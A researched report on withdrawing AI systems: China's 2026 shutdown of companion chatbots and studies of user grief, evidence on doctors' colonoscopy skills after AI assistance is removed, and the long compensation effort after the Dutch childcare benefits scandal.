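China's AI companion rules ban virtual partners only for minors, but three companies closed their companion features to everyone. Tencent removed the one in its Yuanbao chatbot on 30 June. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen followed in July, and *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports how much notice their users had.

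Doubao told users on 3 July that it would switch off their custom characters on 15 July, though they could still view their data in the app until 15 October. Qwen said on 4 July that it planned to disable humanlike and user-made characters on 10 July. Its users would then lose the characters' settings and their old conversations. One user complained that there was no easy way to export chat histories.

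ByteDance also let Doubao users move their characters to Maoxiang, its separate app for AI characters. The two apps' servers are not connected, so users doubted that the characters would stay the same, according to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). ByteDance kept Maoxiang running, which suggests that companies can still offer companions to adults under the new rules. Doubao had described the closure as a product adjustment, but Chinese state media said it was about compliance.

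Some users uninstalled the apps in protest or urged others to call the authorities and the companies. Others uploaded their chat histories to rival apps and tried to recreate their companions. ABC News interviewed a 24-year-old who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years (*Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations*, 2026). She cried for days and found the replacement app unsatisfactory.

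Another user, surnamed Chen, told Sixth Tone about a Doubao character she had modelled on her former boyfriend, using recordings of his voice. She exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it and came to see her use as an addiction that kept her from moving on. After the closure she paid for a copy on another platform, and she said she would gladly pay Doubao to bring the original back. Her account supports the regulators' concern about dependence, but it also suggests that closing one service may not end that dependence if others are available.

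### Reasons and objections

Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) reports that the regulator presented the rules as promoting the healthy development of humanlike AI. The article names emotional dependence and data security among the growing risks. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, argued that dependence on AI can weaken people's ability to resolve conflicts and build deep relationships. Angela Zhang of the University of Southern California thought psychological harm in the United States had given the Chinese government a strong reason to act.

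Critics objected to the policy and to how the closures were handled. Chen Yu, who studies AI companionship at Fudan University, preferred better regulation to outright bans. She said platforms should let users mourn, save their memories and move their characters elsewhere. A 22-year-old designer told ABC News that AI had helped her when she moved to a new city and had no friends her own age there. She also voiced a common suspicion that the government wanted to push women towards having children. ABC News cited no official evidence for that motive.

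These positions are partly compatible. A regulator could require companies to stop encouraging dependence and to give adults several months' notice and a usable copy of their conversations. The companies could have given users more notice than they did in July, because they had known the text of the rules since April. Doubao and Qwen waited about 12 weeks before telling users.

### Measuring grief after an update

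Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues compared two updates to chatbots that people were using as companions. In one, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. In the other, in February 2023, the AI companion app Replika abruptly stopped its chatbots from engaging in erotic roleplay. Italy's data protection authority had raised concerns about minors, but the change also affected adults in other countries.

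*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes the study, which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The researchers classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, written in the 30 days before and after each update.

| | Replika, 2023 | ChatGPT, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13 percent | 20 percent |
| Negative posts after the update | 38 percent | 33 percent |
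| Posts about losing an attachment that also mentioned mental health | about 20 percent | about 15 percent |

Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The percentages in the last row apply only to posts about this kind of loss, so they do not mean that a fifth of Replika users had mental health problems. The study measured language on public forums and made no clinical diagnoses. An upsetting change may also prompt posts from people who would otherwise have stayed silent, which would raise the negative share even if users' average mood stayed the same.

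The share of negative posts rose by 25 percentage points for Replika and 13 for ChatGPT. OpenAI had publicised GPT-5 in advance, while Replika's change came without warning. The difference in negative posts is weak evidence that notice helps, because Replika sells intimacy and many ChatGPT users have no emotional attachment to it. The publicity also did not help people who did not know they would lose GPT-4o.

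The same researchers surveyed Replika users to find out whether the reaction was grief or mere disappointment. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), users expected to mourn their companion more than an app, a car or a game character, but not to be noticeably more disappointed. They expected only the death of a beloved pet to be worse. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* reports another survey, conducted shortly after the update, which found more mourning and worse wellbeing among users who felt that their chatbot had become a different person.

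The increase in negative Replika posts lasted nearly a month, but data from 30 days after an update cannot show how many people were still grieving six months later.

### Does notice or support help?

*Disrupted Companionship*, by Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), is the best comparison of different withdrawals. They collected 30 cases in which a company changed or removed an AI companion, and analysed about 7 million Reddit posts and comments surrounding 19 of them. They used software to estimate how many of these expressed feelings such as anxiety or loneliness, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. To check for wider trends, they also looked at forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa.

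After an average change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10 percent. The odds of suicidal expression rose by 11.5 percent, but the likely range was −1 to 25 percent, so there may have been no change. An 11.5 percent rise in the odds is small in absolute terms. If 2 percent of posts contained suicidal language before, about 2.2 percent would afterwards.

The immediate rise in the odds of suicidal expression was 46 percent larger after changes that took away something the relationship depended on, such as a model or a kind of conversation, than after milder changes. A company can therefore do serious harm without closing the service.

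Do and colleagues compared changes with and without practical help for users. Only 8 of the 30 changes companies made came with help, such as a way to export conversations, temporary access to the old model, a refund or mental health resources. Without such help, the immediate increase in the odds of lonely posts was 49 percent larger. The gap then shrank by 3.8 percent a day and, on these estimates, would close after about ten days.

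This result favours practical help, but it doesn't show which kind works, because the study put refunds and farewell conversations in the same category. Companies that offer help may also differ from those that don't, for example by having more money or more patient customers.

The evidence on whether advance notice helps is mixed. Do and colleagues found no clear difference between people's immediate reactions to announced and unannounced changes. Signs of depression increased slightly faster in the two weeks after unannounced changes, but the data were also consistent with no difference. They also cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2026) in which a warning reduced people's feelings of loss when an immersive session with an AI ended, especially among people who were more attached. The experiment is direct evidence that a warning can help, but losing a chatbot after one session is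 much less serious than losing it after two years.

Users can also do little with advance notice if the company offers no other help. The company behind the companion app Soulmate announced the app's closure about a week in advance but gave users no practical help. Many users in one study tried to recreate their companions on other services.

No controlled study appears to have compared gradual with sudden withdrawal. Character.AI came close to a gradual withdrawal in late 2025, when it limited users under 18 to two hours of open-ended chat a day and later stopped it entirely. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that some users called the ban "absolute hell", but no group lost access all at once for comparison. A company could make the comparison by randomly assigning users to lose the model immediately, after four weeks or after eight weeks, and following all of them for six months. This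 would be unethical if the model were acutely dangerous, because some users would still have access to it for weeks.

Exporting chat histories has a clearer benefit, whether or not it reduces grief. It lets people keep a record of something that mattered to them, which they may also need as evidence if they later claim that the chatbot harmed them. But people can also use the history in repeated attempts to rebuild the companion. In a study of posts from five Reddit forums, Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that users who thought a change was reversible could get stuck repeatedly trying to fix it. People who ended the relationship themselves seemed to find more closure, perhaps because they were already prepared to leave.

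A company can reduce this uncertainty by saying plainly whether the change is permanent. Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed endings that include a clear farewell and encourage users to build human relationships. However, *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a summary posted on OpenAI's forum, notes that they had not tested these designs with users and that not everyone has a welcoming community to turn to.

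Human support is the least studied remedy. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* argues that distress after the sudden loss of a support service may be a normal reaction, but that withdrawal could be more dangerous in rare cases, such as when a user has delusions about the chatbot. Trained staff would be most useful in those cases. None of the studies above tested whether contact with a counsellor helps after a chatbot is withdrawn, so the argument for it relies on clinical judgement.

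### Does keeping the model prolong the harm?

Keeping a model available spares its users a loss, but it also gives them more time to become dependent. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that Replika users' posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups. This is consistent with continuing harm, but people often turned to AI companions after a bereavement or a breakup, which may explain part of the difference.

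Attachment can also make a harmful model harder to withdraw. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model designed to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. Attachment would then be a sustaining effect, because users' opposition would keep the model in service after the company had decided to retire it. Something like this happened in August 2025, when users protested the removal of GPT-4o, although some of them wanted it back for their work.

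After restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI tried a compromise. In September 2025 it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations, whichever model the user had selected. This could protect people in a crisis without taking GPT-4o away from everyone else, but it also interrupted the conversations that attached users valued most. Wu found that such changes to the model's behaviour were the main subject of 8 percent of the #Keep4o posts. OpenAI has not shown whether the switching prevented harm.

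A rough calculation shows when a delay is worthwhile. Suppose that withdrawing a model gradually, rather than switching it off immediately, would spare 200 people serious distress. If the model seriously harms 10 people each week it stays in use, a gradual withdrawal does less harm only if it takes less than 20 weeks. If the model harms 100 people a week, the limit is two weeks. Nobody has published the number of people spared or the number harmed each week for GPT-4o. The calculation also counts all serious harms equally, although a death should count for more than temporary distress.

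Even without these figures, a company can stop new users from starting on a model it plans to retire. This limits how many people become attached without taking anything away from those who already are. For existing users, a fixed final date is better than an open-ended reprieve, which could encourage them to keep campaigning instead of preparing for the loss. If a version is encouraging people to harm themselves, the company should remove it at once and offer human help to the users it cuts off.

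## Doctors' skills after AI assistance is removed

When a hospital turns off an AI tool, it usually falls back on the doctors who did the work before, assuming they can still do it as well as they used to. But unlike an old version of a program, human skill can fade when it isn't used, and newer staff may never have acquired it. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that a cyber-attack could also suddenly take AI support away.

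Accountants at a Finnish IT company had this problem in 2015. For more than a decade, specialised software (not AI) had tracked the value of the company's equipment and other fixed assets with almost no manual work. The company then switched to a general accounting system, which left staff to do many of the calculations in spreadsheets. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, found from interviews that the accountants had lost some of their expertise and had to relearn complex procedures. They thought mistakes were likely, and accountants can be legally responsible for errors in tax reports.

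*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on the case, describes the feedback loop behind such losses. People who rely on automation become complacent, so they pay less attention to the task, practise less and check the results less carefully. Their skills weaken, which gives them more reason to rely on the software. Workers and managers may not notice the decline while the software is running.

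There is less evidence from medicine. The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence of clinicians losing skill, and it was about colonoscopy in Poland.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But the rate also depends on how many of the patients have adenomas, so it can change because the patients change.

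*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marks suspected growths on the screen during the examination. The centres were taking part in a trial, so the AI was on some days and off on others, and the same doctors worked with and without it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

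The study mainly compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. It left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it.

| | Before AI | After, with AI off | After, with AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma | 226 | 145 | 186 |
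| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4 percent | 22.4 percent | 25.3 percent |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent range of 1.6 to 10.5. It fell at all four centres, and the drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination, but these are too rare for a study of this size to rule out a change.

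Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before they had it, although the difference was not statistically significant. The AI may have made up for part of a loss of skill, or something else may have lowered detection whether or not the AI was on.

### Other explanations for the fall

Workload is the most obvious alternative explanation. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, mainly because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre that doctors may have been tired or short of time. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could have shown whether the doctors were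 rushing.

The patients also differed between the two periods. Those in the second were younger (median age 59 instead of 62), which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The researchers adjusted for both, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. The centres with the highest rates at the start also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

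Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they had changed their habits instead. The researchers similarly think that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was marking polyps.

In a 2025 letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues argue that doctors may shift their attention to tasks the AI does not do, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel. This shift becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied to this and other criticism by calling their own study "hypothesis-generating" and asking for rigorous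 trials to find out whether the effect is real.

For a hospital planning to withdraw AI assistance, it matters whether doctors have picked up a bad habit or lost an ability. A habit of waiting for the AI's marker might disappear soon after the AI is removed, but a lost ability would require retraining. The Polish study cannot distinguish the two because the AI was still in use on other days.

### What happened when the AI was removed

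A Norwegian trial came closer to a real rollback. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors over 5,013 colonoscopies performed before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. The trial measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, as a substitute for the adenoma detection rate, which requires laboratory tests.

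| Examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9 percent | 39.5 percent | 36.3 percent |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3 percent | 26.7 percent | 27.2 percent |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. After adjustment for differences such as how many examinations each doctor performed, the less experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start. Their unadjusted average was higher than at the start, partly because the three doctors with the lowest starting rates performed only 56 examinations between them in the last phase.

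The result for experienced doctors is the best available evidence against a lasting loss of skill, but its uncertainty range includes a fall of about 5 percentage points. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. And the measure excludes small polyps, which are easier to miss.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the fall in Poland could be temporary and disappear once the AI is gone. The two results would then be compatible. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

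In Japan, Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who started with detection rates of at least 25 percent kept improving in examinations without AI, while the others showed no significant change. Like the Polish study, this study measured unassisted work while AI was still in use, but found no decline. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but notes that it comes from a single centre and that the research team included developers of the AI. Ordinary learning over the three years could also have hidden a loss of skill.

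### A model of lasting skill loss

None of these studies followed doctors who had relied on AI for a decade, as the accountants had relied on their software. The model by Battu describes what might happen after such heavy use. It has three main variables, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- z is the stock of skill, specifically the ability to handle unfamiliar problems.
- a is how heavily people use AI.
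- s is how much they still diagnose and experiment for themselves.

Without AI, people practise at a level s₀. AI reduces this to s = s₀ − αa, where α is the amount of practice that AI displaces. Skill then changes at the rate

dz/dt = ηsz^γ(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

The first term is the skill people gain through practice, at a speed set by η, and the second is the skill they lose through lack of practice, at a speed set by ρ. If γ is greater than 1, an hour of practice adds much less skill for people who have little left.

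This produces the hysteresis in Battu's model. Once heavy AI use has pushed skill below a threshold, skill does not recover when the AI is withdrawn. Retraining can help, and so can a temporary increase in practice, which lowers the threshold.

In Battu's numerical example (γ = 2, η = 4, ρ = 1, s₀ = 0.85 and α = 0.6), skill settles at about 0.95 without AI and collapses if AI use stays above 0.58. Once the AI is removed, skill recovers if it is still above 0.046. Removing the AI is therefore enough to restore skill unless people have lost about 95 percent of it.

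But recovery becomes slow well before that point. One unit of time here is how long completely unpractised skill takes to fall by 63 percent. Without AI, skill takes 1.2 units to return to 0.9 from a level of 0.5, 5.7 units from 0.1, and about 20 units from 0.05. Withdrawing the AI early would save much of this time.

These numbers are illustrative, and the hysteresis depends on γ being greater than 1. A γ above 1 is more plausible for a whole profession than for one doctor, who can relearn from colleagues.

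The AI must also displace practice (a positive α), and whether it does depends on the tool. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a coding task and then took a quiz about it. Those who used an AI assistant scored 50 percent, compared with 67 percent for the others. In a surgical training experiment, by contrast, trainees practised stitching while AI showed them the path an expert's instruments would take. *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* reports that they outperformed a control group even in tests without guidance. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees in a small Polish study also did better in later colonoscopies if they had learned with AI.

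The Norwegian trial doesn't refute the model, because a few hundred examinations with AI may be too few to push anyone below a threshold. Battu proposes a stronger test, in which groups reach the same level of AI use through different histories. If past use affects how well they handle new problems, and retraining closes the gap between groups, skill probably behaves as the model assumes.

### Practice for a human fallback

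Mori told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". The most common proposal is that doctors regularly work with the AI switched off. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling this practice, in routine work or in simulation, and separately auditing doctors' performance with and without AI.

The Polish study casts doubt on whether unassisted work is enough to maintain skill. After the doctors began using AI, they still did 47 percent of the examinations without it. If their skill really declined, it did so despite far more unassisted practice than most hospitals would schedule. Doctors may also need feedback, for example from a colleague who reviews the recording, because they can't learn from an adenoma that nobody notices. None of the colonoscopy studies tested whether scheduled practice preserves or restores skill.

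For an audit to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a hospital would have to compare about 820 unassisted examinations from before AI was introduced with 820 from after. It could therefore detect such a fall across a department within a reasonable time, but not in one doctor.

Aviation has dealt with the problem for longer. In their reply to critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite research finding that heavy automation had weakened pilots' manual flying skills. US rules require airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, which can be done in an approved simulator. Those who fall short must requalify before they fly passengers again. A hospital could set a similar minimum for the doctors it would rely on if the AI were unavailable. But unlike a pilot after a bad landing, a doctor may not notice a mistake during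 a colonoscopy, so a simulator would have to show doctors afterwards what they had missed.

Nobody appears to have measured how long doctors take to regain a skill lost to AI. The Norwegian trial gives a rough indication for experienced doctors. On average, their examinations after AI was removed took place about four months after their examinations with it, so most of any temporary loss had probably passed by then. The accountants' experience suggests that recovery can be harder after many years of automation.

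Patients get worse care during unassisted practice if the AI works. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) found that adenoma detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at US veterans' hospitals where AI was available, while it fell slightly at the others. If a doctor who performs 500 colonoscopies a year switched the AI off for a tenth of them, and detection fell by the same 4.2 percentage points, the doctor would miss adenomas in about two patients a year that they would have found with AI. Staff time and simulator sessions would also cost money.

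If the hospital withdrew the AI for a year, a 6-point loss of skill would affect about 30 of that doctor's patients. Practice that prevented the whole loss would be worthwhile if this happened more often than about once every 14 years. The practice would be harder to justify if it prevented only part of the loss, or if the fall in Poland had another cause.

Hospitals don't need to preserve every old skill. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. He says in Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, that surgeons can now fix many of those complications without open surgery. This argument holds as long as the new technology remains available. It is weaker for an AI tool that a hospital may have to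 withdraw because of a fault, unless the hospital has another tool without the same fault or can safely postpone the work.

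## Repairing the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Tens of thousands of Dutch families lost their savings because the tax authority wrongly suspected them of fraud, partly on the basis of a risk-scoring model. The authority had stopped using the model by the end of 2020, but in late 2026 the government is still compensating the families. They are much harder to help than doctors who lose a skill while using AI, who can start practising the skill again once the hospital removes the AI.

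### How a benefit became a debt

Dutch parents pay a nursery or childminder themselves and receive a childcare allowance in advance. The tax authority checks the claim later and can demand money back. For years it read the law to mean that parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the bill were entitled to no allowance. If a parent received €12,000 towards a €14,000 bill but could prove paying only €1,800 of the remaining €2,000, the authority could reclaim the whole €12,000. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted this reading until October 2019.

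Officials made the strict rule more harmful. After a benefit fraud scandal in 2013, politicians demanded tougher checks, and investigators stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, often without examining each family's case. Parents whom officials accused of intent or gross negligence could not get an affordable payment plan. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that most of the falsely accused families had low incomes and that the scandal disproportionately hit ethnic minorities.

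A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the government, parliament and the courts had all failed these parents. The cabinet resigned the following month. A second parliamentary inquiry reached a similar verdict in 2024.

### What the model contributed

The tax authority introduced its risk classification model in 2013. The model scored applications by how likely they were to contain errors, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. According to DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021), Amnesty found that this gave non-Dutch applicants higher scores. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in July 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined it €2.75 million.

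Amnesty International and others call the model self-learning, which Amnesty's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) defines as the ability to learn from experience and change without explicit programming. This suggests a feedback loop like the one in predictive policing. Officials would find mistakes in the applications the model selected, and the model would learn from those findings to select similar people. The strict law could have strengthened the loop, because a missing receipt was enough to make an application incorrect. The model might then have learned to pick out parents who struggled with paperwork. The loop is plausible, but its size is unknown because nobody appears to have published how much of the training data came from the model's own selections.

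The model also did not cause the whole scandal. Amnesty International's FAQ *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) calls it a small but important part. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) presents the affair as a warning about algorithms, but its opening example is Chermaine Leysner, a mother whom the authority told in 2012, before the model existed, to repay the allowance she had received since 2008.

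The debts created a clearer feedback loop. Parents who could not repay and could not get a payment plan fell behind on rent and other bills. Other creditors then added fees, which left parents with even less money to repay the tax authority. The debts kept this loop going, and they remained after the authority removed nationality from the model in October 2018 and later withdrew it.

### Finding and paying the victims

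The government could not find the victims by listing everyone the model had flagged, because many had lost their benefits for other reasons. Parents had to come forward themselves by the end of 2023. UHT, an organisation within the same benefits service that had pursued the parents, gave each case a quick first check and then a full assessment, in which a case handler reviewed the records for each year and heard the parent's account. Under a decision of December 2020, every recognised victim receives at least €30,000.

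The full assessment can raise this amount. According to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), damages are 25 percent of the amount the parent wrongly lost, plus €500 for every half-year between the first bad news and the assessment decision. A parent who lost €20,000 and waited 12 years would get €5,000 plus €12,000 in damages, on top of the lost benefit.

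By the end of 2025, UHT had assessed nearly all of the 69,577 applicants and recognised 43,753 of them as victims. These victims received an average of €40,418. The table compares the government's early expectations with later figures, including those that NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reported in October 2026.

| | Expected in 2020 or early 2021 | Later figure |
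|---|---|---|
| Affected parents | About 26,000 | About 70,000 applied and 44,000 recognised |
| Cost | About €500 million | Budget of nearly €12 billion |
| Payment of the €30,000 | By May 2021 for early applicants | Another 3,378 parents paid in 2025 |

The first budget was too small even for the first estimate of 26,000 victims, since paying each of them €30,000 would cost €780 million. In the ministry's February 2026 report, the budget was €11.3 billion, or about €258,000 for each recognised parent, more than six times the average compensation. The rest is for debts, children, former partners, further losses and the organisation itself, which employed the equivalent of 1,889 full-time staff.

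The government aims to offer every parent a final settlement by the end of 2027. Sandra Palmen, the state secretary in charge, was one of the officials who warned early about the injustice. In 1848.nl's *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026), an October letter to parliament, she says the target is under pressure. Two days later, Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported that the government would probably miss it and that a year's delay would cost about €200 million. Support from local councils is due to continue until 2030 in any case.

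### Debts, children and former partners

Without debt relief, much of the compensation would have gone straight to creditors. The government therefore cancels most pre-2021 debts that victims owed to public bodies, and has written off €1.06 billion. It also pays private creditors the arrears that fell due between January 2006 and June 2021, and had spent €215.8 million on this by the end of 2025. 21,227 parents submitted about 242,000 private debts, an average of 11 each.

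Loans from relatives and friends usually qualify only if a court judgment or notarial deed confirms them. A mother who borrowed from her sister to repay the tax authority may therefore still owe her sister. The ministry argues that it is often impossible to tell which part of such a loan is overdue, and that parents can instead claim compensation for the loss that made them borrow.

The timing of help matters as much as the amount. Public creditors pause collection as soon as a parent applies, before anyone has decided whether the parent is a victim. An emergency procedure helped 242 parents with urgent debt problems and prevented evictions and the seizure of household goods over debts that the scheme covers. These protections are weaker for parents abroad, about 1,700 of whom receive support in 45 countries. In *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, July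 2026), Palmen explains that the Netherlands cannot force foreign creditors to pause collection. A foreign government may also cut a parent's welfare payments because of the compensation.

Children of recognised victims get up to €10,000 depending on their age, and 115,368 of the 122,715 known children had received a payment by the end of 2025. Many former partners are entitled to €10,000. Payments take longer when families have split up, because UHT must first find out who has custody of a child. Leysner suffered depression and burnout and separated from her children's father during a nine-year ordeal, Heikkila reported for Politico. Local councils offer help with money, housing, health, family life and work, and had drawn up 23,675 support plans by the end of 2024. The ministry expects some families to need help for many more years.

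### Why repair takes longer than shutdown

The tax authority has to find out what happened to each family before it can compensate them, whereas it could withdraw its model without knowing this. Some of the events happened nearly 20 years ago. At first UHT offered parents a personal file with almost every document about every benefit they had received. These files took so long to compile that most requests stayed in the queue, and UHT later switched to a narrower file. Staff also have to black out other people's details, which they did for 13,547 files in 2025. A trial of less heavily redacted files for lawyers saved little time, because staff still had to decide what to reveal in each one.

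NPO Radio 1 has since reported that a digital vault at the finance ministry held sensitive documents that officials had not shared with the parliamentary inquiry. In a debate published by 1848.nl, a member of parliament put the number at 64 million. Independent investigators are examining the matter, and Palmen wants parents to be told if the vault holds anything relevant to them.

Proving individual losses takes even longer. Parents who lost a job, a home or their health can claim more than the standard damages. Until recently, most of these claims went to the Committee for Actual Damages, an advisory body that asks parents to show that the benefit problems caused each loss and to prove its size. The committee issued about 550 opinions in 2025. At the end of that year, about 8,900 parents who had applied under the older system had not chosen a newer route. At 550 opinions a year, the committee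 would need about 16 years for all of them, which fits Palmen's estimate of 10 to 20 years.

Parents also dispute UHT's decisions. They had filed 19,903 objections by the end of 2025, and about 8,700 were still open. UHT has accepted 37 percent of the objections it ruled on, at least in part. It has also paid €59 million in penalties for missing legal deadlines. The Council of State concluded in June 2026 that the penalties no longer worked as an incentive.

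To speed up claims for further losses, the government now offers two main routes. SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, listens to a parent's story and works out the losses from it. On MijnHerstel, the government's own website, parents list their losses themselves. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that the website can produce an offer within a month, while SGH takes three times as long and has waiting lists in some regions. Four out of five parents still choose SGH, although both routes use the same principles.

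Distrust of the government is an obvious explanation, but some parents may simply want somebody to hear their story. Many got on well with individual officials. In a survey in the third quarter of 2025, parents rated their UHT case handlers 8.2 out of 10 on average.

SGH was supposed to complete 14,000 settlements in 2025 but completed about 1,300. In September 2026 it was closing about 300 cases a month and needed to close at least 675 a month to meet the 2027 target.

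Attempts to improve the scheme have also caused delays. According to a government letter of March 2026 published by 1848.nl, repeated changes led some parents to wait in case a better route appeared. In the letter, the government promised to make no further substantive changes. By July it was revising the procedure again, this time because of the Council of State's ruling.

### Flat payments or individual assessment?

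The argument for a flat payment is that it gets money to people quickly and spares them from proving every loss. Under the government's formula, the amount was also enough for most parents. Official answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house of parliament, show that about 60 percent of recognised victims ended up with exactly €30,000, so the full assessment added nothing to their payment.

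But the flat payment rarely ended the process. UHT recognised roughly 29,000 parents at the first check, and only 3,337 of them gave up their right to a full assessment. The others had little reason to, because the assessment could raise their compensation but not lower it. The government could have offered a larger sum, say €35,000, to parents who accepted it as final. That would have avoided many assessments, but it might have tempted desperate parents to sign away much larger claims, so parents would have needed independent advice before accepting.

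The best evidence for individual assessment is that the first check missed about 14,740 parents, a third of all those recognised as victims. UHT recognised them only when it looked more closely. A flat payment is also far too small for the worst cases. In the full assessment, 5,438 parents were awarded more than €60,000. Of the 1,411 settlements that SGH reached after its pilot phase, about two thirds added more than €60,000 to what the parent had already received.

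Under generous rules, compensation can also go to the wrong people. The newspaper NRC claimed in June 2026 that at least 20,000 parents, nearly half of those recognised, had received compensation wrongly. The dispute is partly about parents whom UHT recognised because it could not show that officials had asked them for documents before stopping their benefits. Government auditors later judged a database of sent letters reliable, but UHT had not used it in the assessments.

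Palmen rejects NRC's figure. In the July letter she argues that the database records only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent replied, and that UHT often had several reasons for recognising someone. She also refuses to repeat the assessments, because this would distress parents and delay the remaining work. Without a new review, nobody can establish the true number. If NRC is right, the wrongly paid minimum sums alone total €600 million, about 5 percent of the whole budget.

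A committee led by Van Dam called for a faster and simpler system for compensating further losses, and the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2025) announced a single list of standard amounts for different kinds of loss. Parents with larger losses can ask for an individual calculation, but they must then show that the benefit problems caused the loss. The standard amounts have not brought quick results so far. After half a year, MijnHerstel had dealt with just over 500 parents, about 75 of whom had signed a settlement.

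Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that a government can refund wrongful debts much faster when they all come from one formula. From 2015 to 2019, the welfare agency spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported. Somebody who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and had to disprove the resulting debt. The government conceded in court in November 2019 that one such debt was unlawful. In May 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million to about 373,000 people, or roughly A$1,900 each. Robodebt used simple arithmetic instead of a learning model, and the agency's records listed the debts, so the agency could refund people without reconstructing their family histories. Compensation for the harm itself took longer. An initial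 class action added A$112 million, and in September 2025, after a royal commission exposed officials' misconduct, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

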